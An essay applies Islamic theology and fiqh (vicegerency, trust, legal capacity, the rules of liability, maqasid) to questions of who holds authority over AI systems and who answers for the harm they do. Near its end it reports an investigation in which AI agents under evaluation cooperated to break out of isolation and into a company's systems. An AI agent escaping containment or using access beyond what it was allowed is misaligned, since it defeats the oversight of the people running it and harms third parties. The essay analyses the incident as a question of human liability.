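Some scholars rejected the phrase altogether. Liew names the Andalusian Ibn Atiyya (died 1147) as the exegete who objected most explicitly. Al-Nawawi, whom IslamQA quotes, disapproved of calling a ruler the khalifah of God. In the story he cited, a man addressed Abu Bakr, the first caliph, by that title, and Abu Bakr replied that he was instead the khalifah of Muhammad.

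Ibn Taymiyya argued on theological grounds that God can have no khalifah. A khalifah stands in for someone who has died or gone away, but God is living and present and needs no one to stand in for him. He thought that, if anything, God is the khalifah of human beings, as in the prayer in which a traveller asks God to take his place with his family.

This reasoning is strong against the view that God has withdrawn and left people in charge. It is weaker against the view that people are deputies under God's supervision, because a king can appoint a governor without leaving the country. My Religion Islam's *Allah has caliphs*, a devotional essay, defends the title with a similar point about the status it implies, arguing that Muhammad's caliphs were not prophets, so God's caliphs need not be gods.

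The Sudanese philosopher Jaafar Sheikh Idris (1931–2025) made a well-known modern case against the doctrine of human vicegerency. islam.wiki's *Is Man the Vicegerent of God?* introduces his work, and the site's chapters retell his argument at length, but their wording should not be taken as his. The chapter *معنى الخليفة في القرآن الكريم* ("The meaning of khalifah in the Noble Qur'an") reviews the related verses. Noah's companions succeeded the people who drowned, the people of Ad succeeded Noah's people, and the people of Thamud succeeded Ad. In each case, the plural of khalifah most naturally means successors. David received authority to judge, but as a particular king with particular instructions.

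The chapter also argues, less convincingly, that the angels' question would be odd if God had just announced a deputy. They might have been surprised because a creature capable of murder was getting such a high position. The chapter is also unreliable on al-Tabari. It credits Ibn Mas'ud with the view that generations succeed one another, but in Fadzli Adam's more detailed account that view belongs to al-Hasan al-Basri, and Ibn Mas'ud's report is one of the sources for the idea of a deputy.

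The verse about David raises another difficulty. Renaissance's *The Baseless Doctrine of Vicegerency of Man* asks why God would single him out if every person is God's khalifah. The question is hard to answer if everyone is a vicegerent from birth, but easier if people can attain the role or fail to. *The Representative Of Allah On Earth*, a Shi'i text, concedes that "khalifah" literally means a successor, but presents being God's representative as the highest perfection a person may reach.

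The wider doctrine still has scholarly defenders. In *The Thematic Domain of Human Succession from God*, Aryan and Mostashreq (2025), writing from Qom, argue that human beings succeed God in both existential and legislative matters. They point to the general wording of Qur'an 2:30 and hold that a successor must share the attributes of the one he succeeds. But that wording fits generations of human beings succeeding one another just as well. The deputy reading has a respectable history, but the verse alone doesn't establish it.

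### How the deputy reading became common

Sufi writers gave vicegerency a cosmic meaning before it entered modern politics. *The Perfect Man in Islam* traces how they combined the idea of God's deputy with the names taught to Adam to form the figure of the Perfect Man, a phrase Ibn Arabi (died 1240) was the first to use. This figure was a spiritual ideal that few people would reach.

Muhammad Iqbal (died 1938), the Indian poet and philosopher, linked human vicegerency to action. His poem *Asrar-i Khudi* describes divine vicegerency as the last stage in the growth of the self, after obedience and self-control. In his later lectures, he cited Qur'an 2:30 to argue that human beings, with all their faults, are meant to represent God on earth. A reviewer in Reading Religion complains that *The Caliphate of Man* (2019), a history of the modern doctrine by the political theorist Andrew March, gives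 Iqbal too little attention.

March treats Mawdudi as the central figure. According to *The Future of Political Islam?*, The New Rambler's review of March's book, the idea that man is God's vicegerent fully entered modern Islamic thought with Mawdudi. He defined a khalifah as a deputy and agent who exercises authority delegated by his principal. In his view, the whole Muslim community held this position and had joint custody of God's sovereignty, so no king or clergy could claim it alone. But the community could authorise a state only to carry out God's law.

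The Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb (executed in 1966) also began from God's sovereignty. Fadzli Adam reports that Qutb thought any Muslim who would judge with absolute justice could be caliph, whatever his descent. Rashid al-Ghannushi, the Tunisian Islamist leader, later tried to reconcile divine sovereignty with popular rule. March (2012), in *Genealogies of Sovereignty in Islamic Political Theology*, describes his solution as a universal covenant of vicegerency and thinks it leaves ambiguities about both divine law and democracy.

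Among Shi'i thinkers, the Iranian commentator Muhammad Husayn Tabataba'i (died 1981) extended the khalifah of 2:30 to Adam's descendants, but he held that nobody could do the perfect justice demanded of David without God's protection from error and sin. The Iraqi jurist Muhammad Baqir al-Sadr, whom Saddam Hussein's government executed in 1980, argued in his last writings that the human community as a whole holds the vicegerency under the supervision of prophets, then imams, and then a senior jurist, who act as witnesses and keep it faithful to its commission.

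March regards this as an intellectual revolution. In the roundtable by March, Anjum and colleagues on his book, he denies that the modern doctrine was just a defensive reply to people who thought Islam incompatible with democracy. Political circumstances still shaped what these writers wanted from the word, which they used against kings, colonial governments and dictators who treated power as their own property. In a book talk recorded at the University of Oxford (2021), the speaker explains that the universal caliphate also limits the community's authority to what God has delegated and commanded.

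### What writers on AI do with the word

Most writers on AI adopt the deputy reading without mentioning that it is disputed. Ibrahim, for example, states that revelation affirms human beings as God's khalifah, and his note cites only Qur'an 2:30. These writers use the word for different purposes, and an important difference is whether it concerns how people behave or who decides.

AbuTaleb and colleagues use khilafah to describe the attitude that engineers and executives should bring to their work. They should see it as stewardship, in which technical decisions have spiritual and social consequences. The paper connects this attitude with *adab*, the good character that professionals need if outside rules are to work. An executive could show this attitude by testing a system thoroughly, refusing to sell it to a secret police force and compensating anyone it harms, even if the system makes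 its decisions without human involvement. The idea is a sensible account of responsible conduct, but it does not establish that people must retain authority.

Ibrahim uses vicegerency to rank people, as moral agents, above the instruments they make. But a higher rank does not by itself require anyone to make a particular decision. A general doesn't have to choose the army's boots just because he outranks the officer who orders them. To argue that people must retain authority over AI, Ibrahim needs his further claim that those who lose control of it fail in their vicegerency. Razzaq and Razzaq's view that technology should assist stewards without displacing their judgement also concerns retained authority. Both conclusions, however, depend on an idea of what a vicegerent must do, which 2:30 does not spell out.

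Outside AI, the most familiar modern use of khilafah is to support care for the earth. In *Vicegerency and Nature*, Murad (2015) calls the idea that humanity is God's vicegerent, and therefore the steward of nature, one of the main rallying cries of Islamic environmentalism. The idea applies to AI because data centres consume electricity and water, though Amaliah bases its concern about water on a covenant instead. Either basis gives a company a reason to build fewer or cleaner data centres, but it doesn't give the company a reason to have a person approve each loan.

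Mawdudi's account of delegated authority gives more direct support than any of these to the idea that humans must retain authority. In Fadzli Adam's summary, a khalifah must not imagine that he owns his authority and can hand it over to anybody he chooses. A writer on AI could use this, much like Abderrahmane's philosophy of trusteeship, to argue that people may not make machines the final authority.

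This argument works against giving the office away, but not against delegating a task. Fadzli Adam even reads Mawdudi as stressing the contribution of the khalifah's own assistants, though the "deputy and agent" in Mawdudi's definition is the khalifah himself. A parliament could let software calculate pensions without giving up its office if it kept the power to change the formula and correct errors. It would give up that office if it forbade any court or later parliament to overturn the software's decisions.

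The political history adds a view, absent from the rules on trusts, about who should have authority. If vicegerency belongs to the community, people outside a company need some say over the rules it applies to them, even if its managers can override their own system. A bank may supervise its lending software properly, but if nobody outside can challenge the criteria, a small group still holds all the authority. Anjum, in *Islamic Political Theology*, similarly holds that the Qur'an does not teach rule by a class of men authorised by God, and that for Sunnis the community as a whole succeeded the Prophet.

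None of the AI articles discussed here develops this argument, although it draws on the tradition from which they took the word "khilafah". The argument supports public control over the systems that govern people's lives, but it offers little help in deciding whether an official should look at each case.

### If khalifah only means successor

The second step of the general argument, that people answer for the power they use, doesn't depend on reading 2:30 as calling humans God's deputies. Even if the critics are right that the verse describes only human beings who succeed earlier creatures or one another, other verses still make those successors answerable. In 10:14, God tells people that he made them successors on earth to see how they would act, and in 6:165 he connects their position with a test.

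Coming after someone does not give a person the right to decide anything, still less the duty to decide it personally. Critics of the deputy reading therefore usually turn to amanah to explain human authority. Another chapter of the retelling of Idris, islam.wiki's *الأمانة لا السيادة* ("Trust, not sovereignty"), argues that human authority is real but comes from God and lasts only while people keep to his terms. This is a plausible account of legitimate rule, but it relies on the idea of a trust, so khilafah no longer independently supports the claim that answering for a decision requires authority over it.

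On the successor reading, human beings can themselves be succeeded, an awkward implication that writers on AI do not seem to have noticed. In 6:133, God warns people that he could remove them and put whomever he wills in their place, just as he produced them from the descendants of others. In this verse and others like it, God makes the replacement, usually because the earlier people did wrong. The verses do not permit people to arrange their own replacement, so they do not support the claim, which an enthusiast for artificial minds could make, that machines are simply the next inhabitants of the earth. They do count against any claim that human beings have a permanent right to their position.

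God orders David to judge truthfully in 38:26, even if khalifah there means only the successor of an earlier prophet or king. Ibn Kathir extends this order to everyone in authority, which makes it relevant to a modern judge who receives a computer's estimate that a defendant will reoffend. She has to ask whether the estimate is true of this man, and she cannot do that if she accepts every high score without looking at the reasons for it.

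Supporters of automation could answer from the same verse, which tells David not to follow his desires. A program has no anger, no relatives to favour and no wish for a bribe, which is a real advantage in some courts. But it may reproduce the preferences of whoever chose its data and targets, and it will not be ashamed of a bad ruling. David recognised his mistake before anyone appealed. A court that uses software needs somebody to recognise the software's mistakes, whether by reviewing individual cases or by checking the results for a pattern of errors.

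### Does a machine that knows more have a better claim?

In the story of the names, Adam differs from the angels in what he knows. The retelling of Idris concludes that the khalifah's distinguishing feature is cognitive and not political. This supports its argument against human sovereignty, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to exclude machines from the role. If Adam is khalifah because he knows more than the angels, a system that knows more than any human might seem better qualified.

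The order of events in the Qur'an suggests that knowledge alone does not make someone a khalifah, though applying this to AI is new. God announces the khalifah before he teaches Adam anything, so Adam does not earn the position by showing what he knows. God uses Adam's knowledge to answer the angels' objection to a choice he has already made. Adam then tells the angels the names God taught him, but nothing suggests that they now share his role.

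Commentators also disagreed about what the names were. Al-Tabari thought they were the names of the angels and of Adam's descendants, while Ibn Kathir preferred the names of all things. On al-Tabari's view, the story is about specific knowledge that God gave to Adam, and it would be strange to read it as a general scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people.

Some writers who defend human vicegerency do not base it on knowledge alone. In *The Vicegerency of Man*, Sabet (2003) reviews a book by Abd al-Majid al-Najjar, who treats reason and revelation as complementary tools with which human beings carry out the role. On this view, knowledge helps the vicegerent do his work but does not entitle him to the office. The Indian Sufi Ahmad Sirhindi (died 1624), whom My Religion Islam quotes, held that a thing cannot be the caliph of its origin unless it was created with the origin's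 attributes. A machine with vast knowledge but no will or mercy of its own would fail this test, although a critic could reply that many human beings resemble God very little in these respects.

The Week's *Artificial intelligence and being* (2026) applies a similar distinction to AI. It argues that AI has no intention or religious obligation and can simulate sense but cannot embody wisdom (*hikmah*), so giving it authority over knowledge reverses the proper order. The point about obligation, if correct, disqualifies a machine however much it knows. The point about wisdom is harder to assess, because the wiser adviser may not always have the better answer when, for example, a patient wants to know which of two treatments will probably save her.

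A better-informed adviser deserves to be heard, even if it isn't entitled to the office. The Qur'an mentions another case David judged, in which one man's sheep strayed into another man's field at night (21:78–79). According to the commentators, David awarded the sheep to the owner of the field, but his son Solomon suggested that the owner only use the sheep until the other man had restored the crop. God gave Solomon the right understanding of the case, and the commentators say David adopted his solution.

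David remained khalifah even though Solomon understood the case better, and he did not treat his position as a reason to keep an inferior ruling. Applied to AI, the story supports a judge who takes good advice from a program and gives the judgment herself, but not one who ignores better advice because a machine produced it. The story shows only that taking advice is compatible with holding authority. It does not settle whether David could have let Solomon decide all such cases in future.

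### Does vicegerency license domination?

Political defenders of the deputy reading rarely discuss the risk that human beings, if they rule the earth in God's name, could conclude that everything else on it exists for their use. In *Überprüfung der Lehre des Gottes Kalifen in Anbetracht des Umweltschutzes*, a German-language article on the doctrine and environmental protection, Shavarani says that defining man as God's deputy leads humans to claim sovereignty and superiority over the universe, although the phrase "God's deputy on earth" does not occur in the Qur'an.

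Sarra Tlili argues in *Animals in the Qur'an* (2012) that later readers imposed a human-centred outlook on the text, and she disputes that khalifah makes people God's vicegerents over other creatures. The Qur'an contains good evidence for her case. In 6:38, the animals and birds are communities like human beings, and in 40:57 the creation of the heavens and the earth is greater than the creation of humankind.

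Defenders answer that a deputy does not own what he is entrusted with. Murad takes his account of the human role from the Iranian philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr's idea of "pontifical man", in the old sense of a bridge-builder between heaven and earth. He reflects God's order in the world and looks after the world accordingly. Nasr contrasts him with Promethean man, who has rebelled against heaven and treats the earth as his possession. On this view, environmental destruction comes from forgetting God, not from the doctrine of vicegerency.

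The answer works as a statement of what the doctrine requires. Al-Tabari's condition that God's representatives must obey him and act justly supports it, as does the angels' fear of corruption and bloodshed, which cannot reasonably be read as permission. The answer does less to show how believers will behave. A mine owner who sees himself as God's steward may be more careful with a river than his competitors, or he may be more confident that he is entitled to it. Only evidence of how believers act could settle this, and the theological argument provides none.

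The objection also applies to using khilafah to rank people above machines. Current software may have no interests that domination could injure, but the ranking can harm people and animals if those in charge of the machines regard their own control as good in itself. Stewardship would judge that control by what it does for those in the steward's care. Suppose a water authority's program divides a river between farms and a wetland. An official who overrides it every summer in favour of the farms, on the grounds that human needs come first, keeps his authority but may be a bad steward.

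## Why machines cannot answer for harm, and which people must

A court can question an official who manages a river badly, and believers expect God to question him too. The argument about AI assumes that nobody can question a program in this way, because only a being with reason, will and religious obligation can hold the trust. The rules jurists worked out long ago about who can owe what to whom also exclude machines, but for a slightly different reason from the one writers on AI usually give.

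### Capacity

A well-known hadith exempts three kinds of people from the obligations of a mukallaf: the sleeper until he wakes, the child until he grows up and the insane person until he recovers his reason. They do not sin if they miss a prayer during that time.

Legal capacity (ahliyyah) is wider. Jurists called the capacity to hold rights and duties *ahliyyat al-wujub*, capacity of obligation. Every human being has it from birth, and an unborn child has part of it, since it can inherit but cannot owe anything. The capacity for acts with legal effect, *ahliyyat al-ada'* or capacity of performance, depends on understanding, so a toddler has none and it grows with age. In Hanafi law, a child who understands what a sale is can accept a gift without a guardian's approval but needs that approval to sell, while a sane adult can do both without it.

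Jurists held that a person's debts attach to his *dhimma*, a kind of account that comes with being human. The Hanafi jurist al-Sarakhsi (died around 1090) wrote that when God created human beings to carry his trust, he gave them reason and a dhimma so that they could owe duties. This connects the theory of capacity to the verse on the amanah (trust). Under that theory, a program has neither kind of capacity.

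In *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence and Its Adoption*, Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues (2026) apply this to Islamic banks, where software can already rebalance a portfolio or carry out a sale without human involvement. They hold that because AI has no ahliyyah, responsibility for such transactions stays with human beings or legal entities. They also ask how these transactions can meet an Islamic contract's requirements of agency, consent and intention.

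AbuTaleb and colleagues hold that only a mukallaf can cause harm in the legal sense. The classical rule is less strict. An infant who breaks a neighbour's jar is not a mukallaf, yet he owes its price out of his own property. Under the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of 1869–1876 that codified Hanafi law, his guardian does not have to pay. A sleeper who rolls onto the jar and breaks it also owes its price. Jurists explained this by distinguishing commands, which require someone who understands them, from rules that attach a consequence to an event.

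So a machine is exempt from liability because it has no dhimma and no property; its lack of reason would not be enough by itself. This makes the barrier to liability weaker than if it rested on reason, because property is something a legislature can give a machine and reason is not.

### Intention

An act counts as worship only if it is done with intention (*niyyah*). A man who is too busy to eat or drink all day has not fasted, because he did not intend to. Islam Online's Arabic article on AI and legal rulings (2023) asks whether a robot that recites the Qur'an correctly could lead the prayer, and whether it would need to be ritually pure first. If prayer requires intention, a robot that has none is not praying, however well it recites.

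Intention also matters for statements that bring about what they say, such as "I sell you this" or a judge's ruling. Hamid Derayati, a seminary professor from Mashhad, made this point at the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's session in Putrajaya, Malaysia, in late 2026. According to ABNA's *Iranian Fiqh Delegation Takes Active Role in First Day*, he argued that AI cannot issue a judgment because this takes intention and will. Some jurists don't require an arbitrator to have all the qualifications of an official judge, so he considered treating the system as an arbitrator, but concluded that it would still lack intention.

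Derayati would still permit AI judgments if the systems became more accurate than judges. The judiciary would have to supervise the systems, a senior judge would have to carry out their rulings, the software would need regular updates, and people would have to review random samples of the decisions. He reasons from the Qur'an that people should establish justice, and that they can do so by creating the means for it. ABNA does not explain how this overcomes his objection, though perhaps the senior judge supplies the intention.

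The rules on hunting with dogs are a precedent for human intention working through something that is not human. A hunter may eat what his trained dog catches if he sent the dog and pronounced God's name. Muhammad told one hunter not to eat the game if the dog had eaten some of it, because it might have been hunting for itself. The dog must be carrying out the hunter's intention, though it needs none of its own.

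Hamid Shahriari, another Iranian delegate, further weakens the case against machine judges. According to IRIB News's Persian account of his study, he holds that a judge or mufti must have reason, adulthood, justice and the ability to do ijtihad (independent legal reasoning) because these qualities help him reach the correct ruling. If that is their only purpose, a machine that reached correct rulings more reliably would seem to serve it without them. IRIB News does not say that he draws this conclusion.

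Razzaq and Razzaq object that delegating to machines undermines intention. This objection is persuasive for worship and sin, but it matters much less for compensation, because a debt can arise without any intention.

### Who can be held to a ruling?

AbuTaleb and colleagues also make an argument that depends less on what a machine is. They consider the objection that teachers and culture "program" a scholar much as data trains a model. They reject the materialism behind this objection, but add that the comparison would fail even if scholars were trained much as models are. A scholar can set out the reasoning behind a ruling, other people can hold him to it, and he is liable for it before God and the community. A model's output lacks this "accountable authorship", as they call it, because it comes from an opaque statistical process and no author can supply the reasoning or answer for it.

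They also list the scholar's intention among the differences. Intention requires a mind, but the argument does not depend on it. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo (2026) cites a hadith that places the sin of an uninformed fatwa on the person who gave it. A mufti can bear this burden because he is a mukallaf. The newspaper says it is not yet clear who is responsible if a machine's mistaken ruling breaks up a marriage.

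Accountability requires reasons, and it also requires that someone can hold whoever gives them to what they said. A chatbot can produce reasons, and they may be better organised than some jurists', but the second requirement is harder to meet. If a mufti gives one reason on Monday and a contrary one on Tuesday, his questioner can confront him, and he has to withdraw one of them or lose his standing. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that contradicts itself, but the model has no standing or property to lose. This is a fact about its social and legal position, and it would remain true even if the model could think.

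The argument allows a machine to draft a ruling. A jurist who checks the draft, understands its reasoning and signs it becomes its author. If he signs without reading it, he is its author in name only, because he couldn't defend the ruling if questioned. Requiring a jurist to be able to defend a ruling supports human authority over rulings more directly than the argument from capacity does, because he needs the chance to reject the reasons he must defend.

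It is less clear how far this extends beyond rulings. Nobody needs an author for each activation of a car's anti-lock brakes. A loan applicant does want reasons, but the bank's directors could be the authors of published lending criteria and answer for those, without anyone justifying each refusal separately. The fiqh academies already issue rulings with many authors, so authorship can be shared.

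### Could a machine become a legal person?

Islamic law has long let things other than human beings hold property. The main examples are the *waqf*, an endowment whose founder permanently dedicates property to a purpose such as a mosque or a hospital, and the public treasury. Some Shafi'i jurists said a mosque can own property as a free person can. The treasury received estates without heirs and owed stipends to officials. Among Hanafis, it also paid compensation when a judge's honest mistake led to a wrongful punishment such as an amputation. The Syrian jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa (died 1999) used such cases to argue that fiqh already contained the idea of a legal person.

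The precedent is imperfect. Later Hanafis said that a waqf has no dhimma, so its administrator had to borrow on its behalf and repay the debt from the waqf's income. Even on al-Zarqa's view, a human being acts for the waqf or the treasury, whereas an AI system appears to act for itself.

A closer precedent is the slave whose master authorised him to trade. The slave made his own contracts, and his creditors could generally claim only against the business and the slave's own monetary value. The Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani has used this example to support limited liability for companies. The financial arrangement fits an AI agent rather well, but the slave was a human being with religious obligations who answered to God for cheating a customer.

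The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI in general, on certain conditions, and recommends studying whether the law may grant AI legal personality. The Academy has thus neither ruled out the idea nor endorsed it.

Other statements from 2026 mostly keep responsibility with people. The Academy's Secretary-General said in June that people remain ethically and religiously responsible for agent systems in finance, according to the Academy's *His Excellency the Secretary-General of the Academy Affirms the Importance of Directing*. The same month, participants at an Islamic finance conference in Doha compared agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to a contract of agency. Al Jazeera's Arabic report on the conference (2026) adds that they thought no single legal classification covered every case. The Arabic term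 for agentic AI uses *wakil*, the word for a legal agent, which may have encouraged the comparison. A wakil must be sane and understand what he is doing, so the comparison works better if the bank is the agent and the software its instrument.

The conference also recommended turning a waqf founder's conditions into algorithms that nobody can alter, and leaving final legal and religious responsibility with the human administrator. These proposals are hard to reconcile. A founder's conditions already bind the administrator, but a judge could allow him to depart from some of them, for instance by exchanging a ruined building for a useful one. If the code cannot change, the administrator is responsible for something that neither he nor the judge can correct.

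The question of legal personality was still open in December 2026. The Academy's next session met in Putrajaya from 30 November to 3 December, and the Egyptian newspaper Youm7 (2026) reported on the last day that committees were working on the draft resolutions. Iran's Young Journalists Club (2026) does not list legal personality among the main themes in its Persian summary of the 28 papers on AI and digital matters. It reports that one reason the papers gave against letting AI issue fatwas or judgments by itself was its lack of independent religious and legal responsibility.

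In *The Legal Effects and Implications of Granting Legal Personality to Artificial Intelligence*, Farajpour, Mahmoudi Moghadam and colleagues compare Iranian and European law and suggest a compromise in which AI has limited legal personality, combined with clear rules on the liability of its producer, operator and supervisor. With those rules in place, the main thing legal personality could add is a fund to compensate victims quickly. Without them, a company could give its AI agent $10,000, let it cause $1 million in damage and tell the victims to sue the agent.

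One unusual proposal would hold the machine itself to account. In *Exploring the Potential of Blockchain Technology for AI Accountability*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Ramli (2025) models AI accountability on Raqib and Atid, the angels who record each person's deeds. He would log a system's "thoughts", "intentions" and actions on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and evaluate them at the end of the system's working life in a metaphorical Day of Judgment. One of his graphs plots good deeds against bad ones, with a "Paradise Model" and a "Hellfire Model".

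Ramli admits that defining intention for AI is difficult. He suggests inferring it from how the system's output changes when its input changes, but this shows what affects a decision, not whether the system intended it, and a thermostat would pass the same test. A blockchain can show that nobody altered the system's log afterwards, but not that the log described the system correctly. A reliable log would still help investigators judge the people involved, for example by showing which engineer disabled a safeguard.

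### How the law traces harm to people

The rules of daman (liability) first distinguish a direct causer (*mubashir*) from an indirect initiator (*mutasabbib*). In the Majalla's example, someone who cuts the cord of a hanging lamp, so that the lamp falls and breaks, has destroyed the cord directly and the lamp indirectly.

Someone who directly causes harm must pay for it even if he meant no harm and did nothing forbidden. Someone who causes it indirectly must pay only if he did something wrong and the connection to the harm is firmly established. For example, a man who digs a pit in a public road without permission must pay for an animal that falls in, but he owes nothing if the pit is on his own land.

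When one person causes harm directly and another indirectly, the direct causer normally pays. If someone throws a neighbour's sheep into a pit that someone else dug in the road, the thrower owes the sheep's price. AbuTaleb and colleagues note an exception for harm that cannot rationally be traced to the direct causer. In a classical example, a judge orders a man to pay a debt on the word of two witnesses, who later retract. The witnesses must compensate the man instead of the judge doing so, because the judge had to act on their testimony.

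A man who breaks a jar despite taking care is liable for it, though he has not sinned. Someone who tells a thief where a neighbour keeps her savings has sinned, but only the thief owes her the money.

AI complicates these rules if it can be neither a direct causer nor an indirect initiator. One solution is to treat the system like an arrow, which makes its user the direct causer, liable without proof of fault. Islam Online comes close to this, saying that, on the most likely view, a robot's owner is liable if the robot malfunctions at work. Another solution is to treat the system's behaviour as an event that people caused indirectly, so the victim must show that one of them did wrong. Shahriari takes this approach, holding the designer, programmer or user liable for overstepping or negligence.

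AbuTaleb and colleagues call AI a tool, which suggests the arrow, but they mostly discuss negligence and foreseeable harm, which suggests indirect causation. They do not clearly choose between the two, and the choice determines who bears the loss when nobody was careless.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a bakery owner wants a bank loan to buy an oven. The bank has promised in writing to lend to anyone who meets its published criteria. Relying on that promise, she pays a 2,000 dollar deposit, which the seller may keep if she cannot pay the rest. A data supplier sells the bank records of utility payments and mobile phone use, which Zulkepli and colleagues mention as alternative data for credit scoring. The supplier has attached a neighbour's unpaid electricity bills to her name. As a result, a developer's model gives her a bad score and a loan officer refuses her application. She loses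 the deposit and, by her own estimate, 15,000 dollars in profit.

She probably cannot recover the profit. Hanafi jurists generally did not charge rent even to a man who seized someone's house and occupied it, so they would hardly compensate her for profits she had only hoped for. Shafi'is and Hanbalis did charge him rent, but the use of an existing house is more certain than the earnings of an oven she never had.

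The deposit is a better claim because of the promise. In 1988 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy held that a promise is legally binding if it depends on a condition and the other person has incurred costs because of it, and that anyone who breaks such a promise without excuse must carry it out or pay for the actual loss. Without a promise, the bank would have been free to refuse her, and under the Majalla an act the law permits creates no liability.

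If she relies on the rules of causation, the position is roughly as follows.

| Party | As direct causer | As indirect initiator | If another person's act comes in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Not liable | Liable if it was careless with the records | May still be liable, like the witnesses, if the bank had to rely on it |
| Developer | Not liable | Liable if it skipped proper tests or hid a known fault | Probably not liable if the bank knew of the fault and used the model anyway |
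| Bank | Liable if the model counts as its instrument and the refusal as the direct cause | Liable if it ignored errors or offered no way to correct them | Should be liable if it left the officer no real choice |
| Loan officer | Liable if the refusal counts as the direct cause | Liable if he could have checked the file and did not | Likely to be the first to pay |

The refusal resembles the cord because the officer caused it directly, while the deposit resembles the lamp because the applicant lost it when the seller then kept it. On this reading, all four parties are at most indirect initiators, and the applicant has to prove that at least one of them did wrong.

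A court that called the refusal the direct cause might make the officer pay alone, although he earns the least and knows the least about the model. Saying that he followed orders would not help him much. Under the Majalla, an act belongs to the person who does it, not the one who ordered it, unless that person was compelled. By compulsion, classical jurists meant threats such as death or maiming, and losing a job falls well short of that. If courts ruled this way, a bank could protect itself by putting a poorly paid employee between its software and its customers.

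Hanafi law has a fairer rule for workshops. If a launderer's assistant tore a customer's cloth while doing the work properly, the launderer paid. Applied to the bank, this rule would put the loss on the people who chose the model and set the officer's quota. It also reverses the sixth step of the general argument, because it suggests that whoever has authority over a decision must answer for it. This principle is easier to defend, but it still lets the bank automate the decision as long as it pays for the harm.

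Now suppose everyone was careful. The supplier's records were correct, the developer tested the model well, and the bank gave the officer time to read the file. He read it and agreed with the model, which had scored her badly because her payments looked like those of people who default. She would have repaid every instalment. If the published criteria included the bank's own assessment of risk, the bank broke no promise. Nobody did anything wrong, so no indirect initiator is liable and she bears the loss.

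The same can happen when several people were slightly careless and nobody can tell whose mistake changed the score, because the rules require a firm connection between the wrong and the harm. Razzaq and Razzaq observe that opaque models make it hard to identify who is responsible. Under these rules, opacity also benefits whoever made the model opaque, because it makes the victim's case harder to prove.

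AbuTaleb and colleagues trace every harm back to human choices. This is plausible for answerability before God, but it doesn't follow that someone owes compensation for every harm. Their comparison of developers with physicians illustrates the difference. A hadith makes an unqualified person who practises medicine liable for the harm he does, but a competent doctor who treats a patient properly and with consent owes nothing if the patient dies.

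Jurists could close this gap by extending the maxim that whoever takes the profit bears the loss, which would make the bank liable, or by setting up a fund modelled on the treasury that pays for judges' mistakes. Either would be a new ruling. Meanwhile, a bank director who knows that the system confuses neighbours' records, and decides that fixing it costs too much, may have sinned gravely even if no applicant can prove that the decision harmed them.

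### Children, animals and agents that break out

AbuTaleb and colleagues reject the idea that the law should treat AI like a small child who breaks something in a shop or a trained dog that does harm by accident, even though AI also does things that nobody told it to do. Developers can constrain an AI system through guardrails, certainty thresholds, output checks and human approval. AbuTaleb and colleagues argue that harm generally arises because companies deploy immature or opaque systems in risky settings, often for speed or profit, and not because the systems cannot be constrained.

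Comparing software to a child calls for caution. The child, not the parent, pays for harm the child causes, so applying the same rule to software would leave the victim with a claim against something that owns nothing.

Islamic rules on harm by animals would support human accountability for machines better than they first appear to. One hadith says that injuries by animals create no liability, but jurists limited this to harm that nobody could be expected to prevent. In Hanafi law, a rider pays for what his horse tramples because he can steer it, but not if it kicks someone behind him while moving, since he cannot prevent that. If he stops the horse in the road and it kicks a passer-by, he does pay, because he could have avoided stopping there. So a person can be liable for an animal he could not fully control if he chose to put it where it could do harm.

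Elsewhere in the same paper, AbuTaleb and colleagues are less certain that AI is only a tool than in their section on liability, where they treat it as nothing more than a programmable artefact. They say jurists must examine whether AI is only a tool, or whether its autonomy, its learning and the outputs that no programmer intended or foresaw call for new treatment.

A recent incident tests their premise that developers can constrain AI by design. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI agents had worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while under evaluation in July. The agents were supposed to be isolated. The application of the liability rules to this case is this report's own.

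The incident counts against the premise if the premise means that developers' constraints work reliably. It does not refute the weaker claim that OpenAI had other choices, such as using stronger barriers or not running the evaluation. That claim is enough to keep responsibility with people, but it changes what they are responsible for. If a developer cannot reliably control how its agents behave, its most important decision is whether to run them, and behind what barriers.

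Whether a court would award damages is harder to say. If nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, no human is obviously the direct causer, unless the agents count as instruments of whoever ran them. Muslim jurists disagreed about a similar case, in which a man opens someone else's cage and the bird flies away. Abu Hanifa (died 767) said that the man does not owe the bird's price unless he frightened it out, since it left by its own choice. The Hanbali jurist Ibn Qudama (died 1223) said that he does owe it, because it is in a bird's nature to flee and only the cage keeps it in, so opening the cage is like cutting the cord of a hanging lamp.

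The dispute concerns the loss of the bird, not damage it did elsewhere, and building a weak cage is not quite the same as opening one. Even so, Ibn Qudama's reasoning suits agents that stay within bounds only because of a barrier. On his view, the agents' own behaviour does not excuse the person responsible for the barrier. Abu Hanifa's view might excuse that person, and a well-advised company would cite it in its defence.

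If the harm was caused indirectly, the victim would also have to show that the people in charge did something wrong, and that depends on what they could have foreseen. Before July, a developer might have argued that nobody expected supposedly isolated agents to cooperate in an attack. Anyone who now runs similar agents behind similar barriers will find that much harder to argue.

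## Maqasid al-shari'a: which decisions should stay with people

Trust and vicegerency explain why people answer to God for the systems they use, and the liability rules help to work out who pays when those systems do harm. A hospital manager who accepts all this still doesn't know which decisions her staff have to make themselves. To decide this, writers on AI usually turn to the maqasid, the objectives of Islamic law. They ask what the law protects and which of these goods a decision puts at risk, and they want people to stay in charge where the risk is serious.

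### Five goods and three ranks

IIIT's *Maqasid Al Shariah A Civilizational Perspective* traces the first main period of the theory to al-Juwayni (died 1085), who proposed five levels of aims, and his student al-Ghazali, who used three levels and tied them to a definition of benefit. Islam101's *Al-Ghazali on Sharia* reproduces the passage in which he defines a benefit as whatever protects the five goods of religion, life, intellect, lineage and property, and a harm as whatever fails to protect them. He meant the definition to be restrictive, since he had just refused to count everything people find useful as a benefit in the legal sense.

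He illustrated the five goods mostly with punishments. Retaliation for murder protects life, the penalty for drinking wine protects the intellect, and the penalty for theft protects property.

The three levels rank benefits by how badly people need them. Al-Shatibi gave the fullest classical account of this ranking, and most of the classical examples below are his. The modern examples are only analogies.

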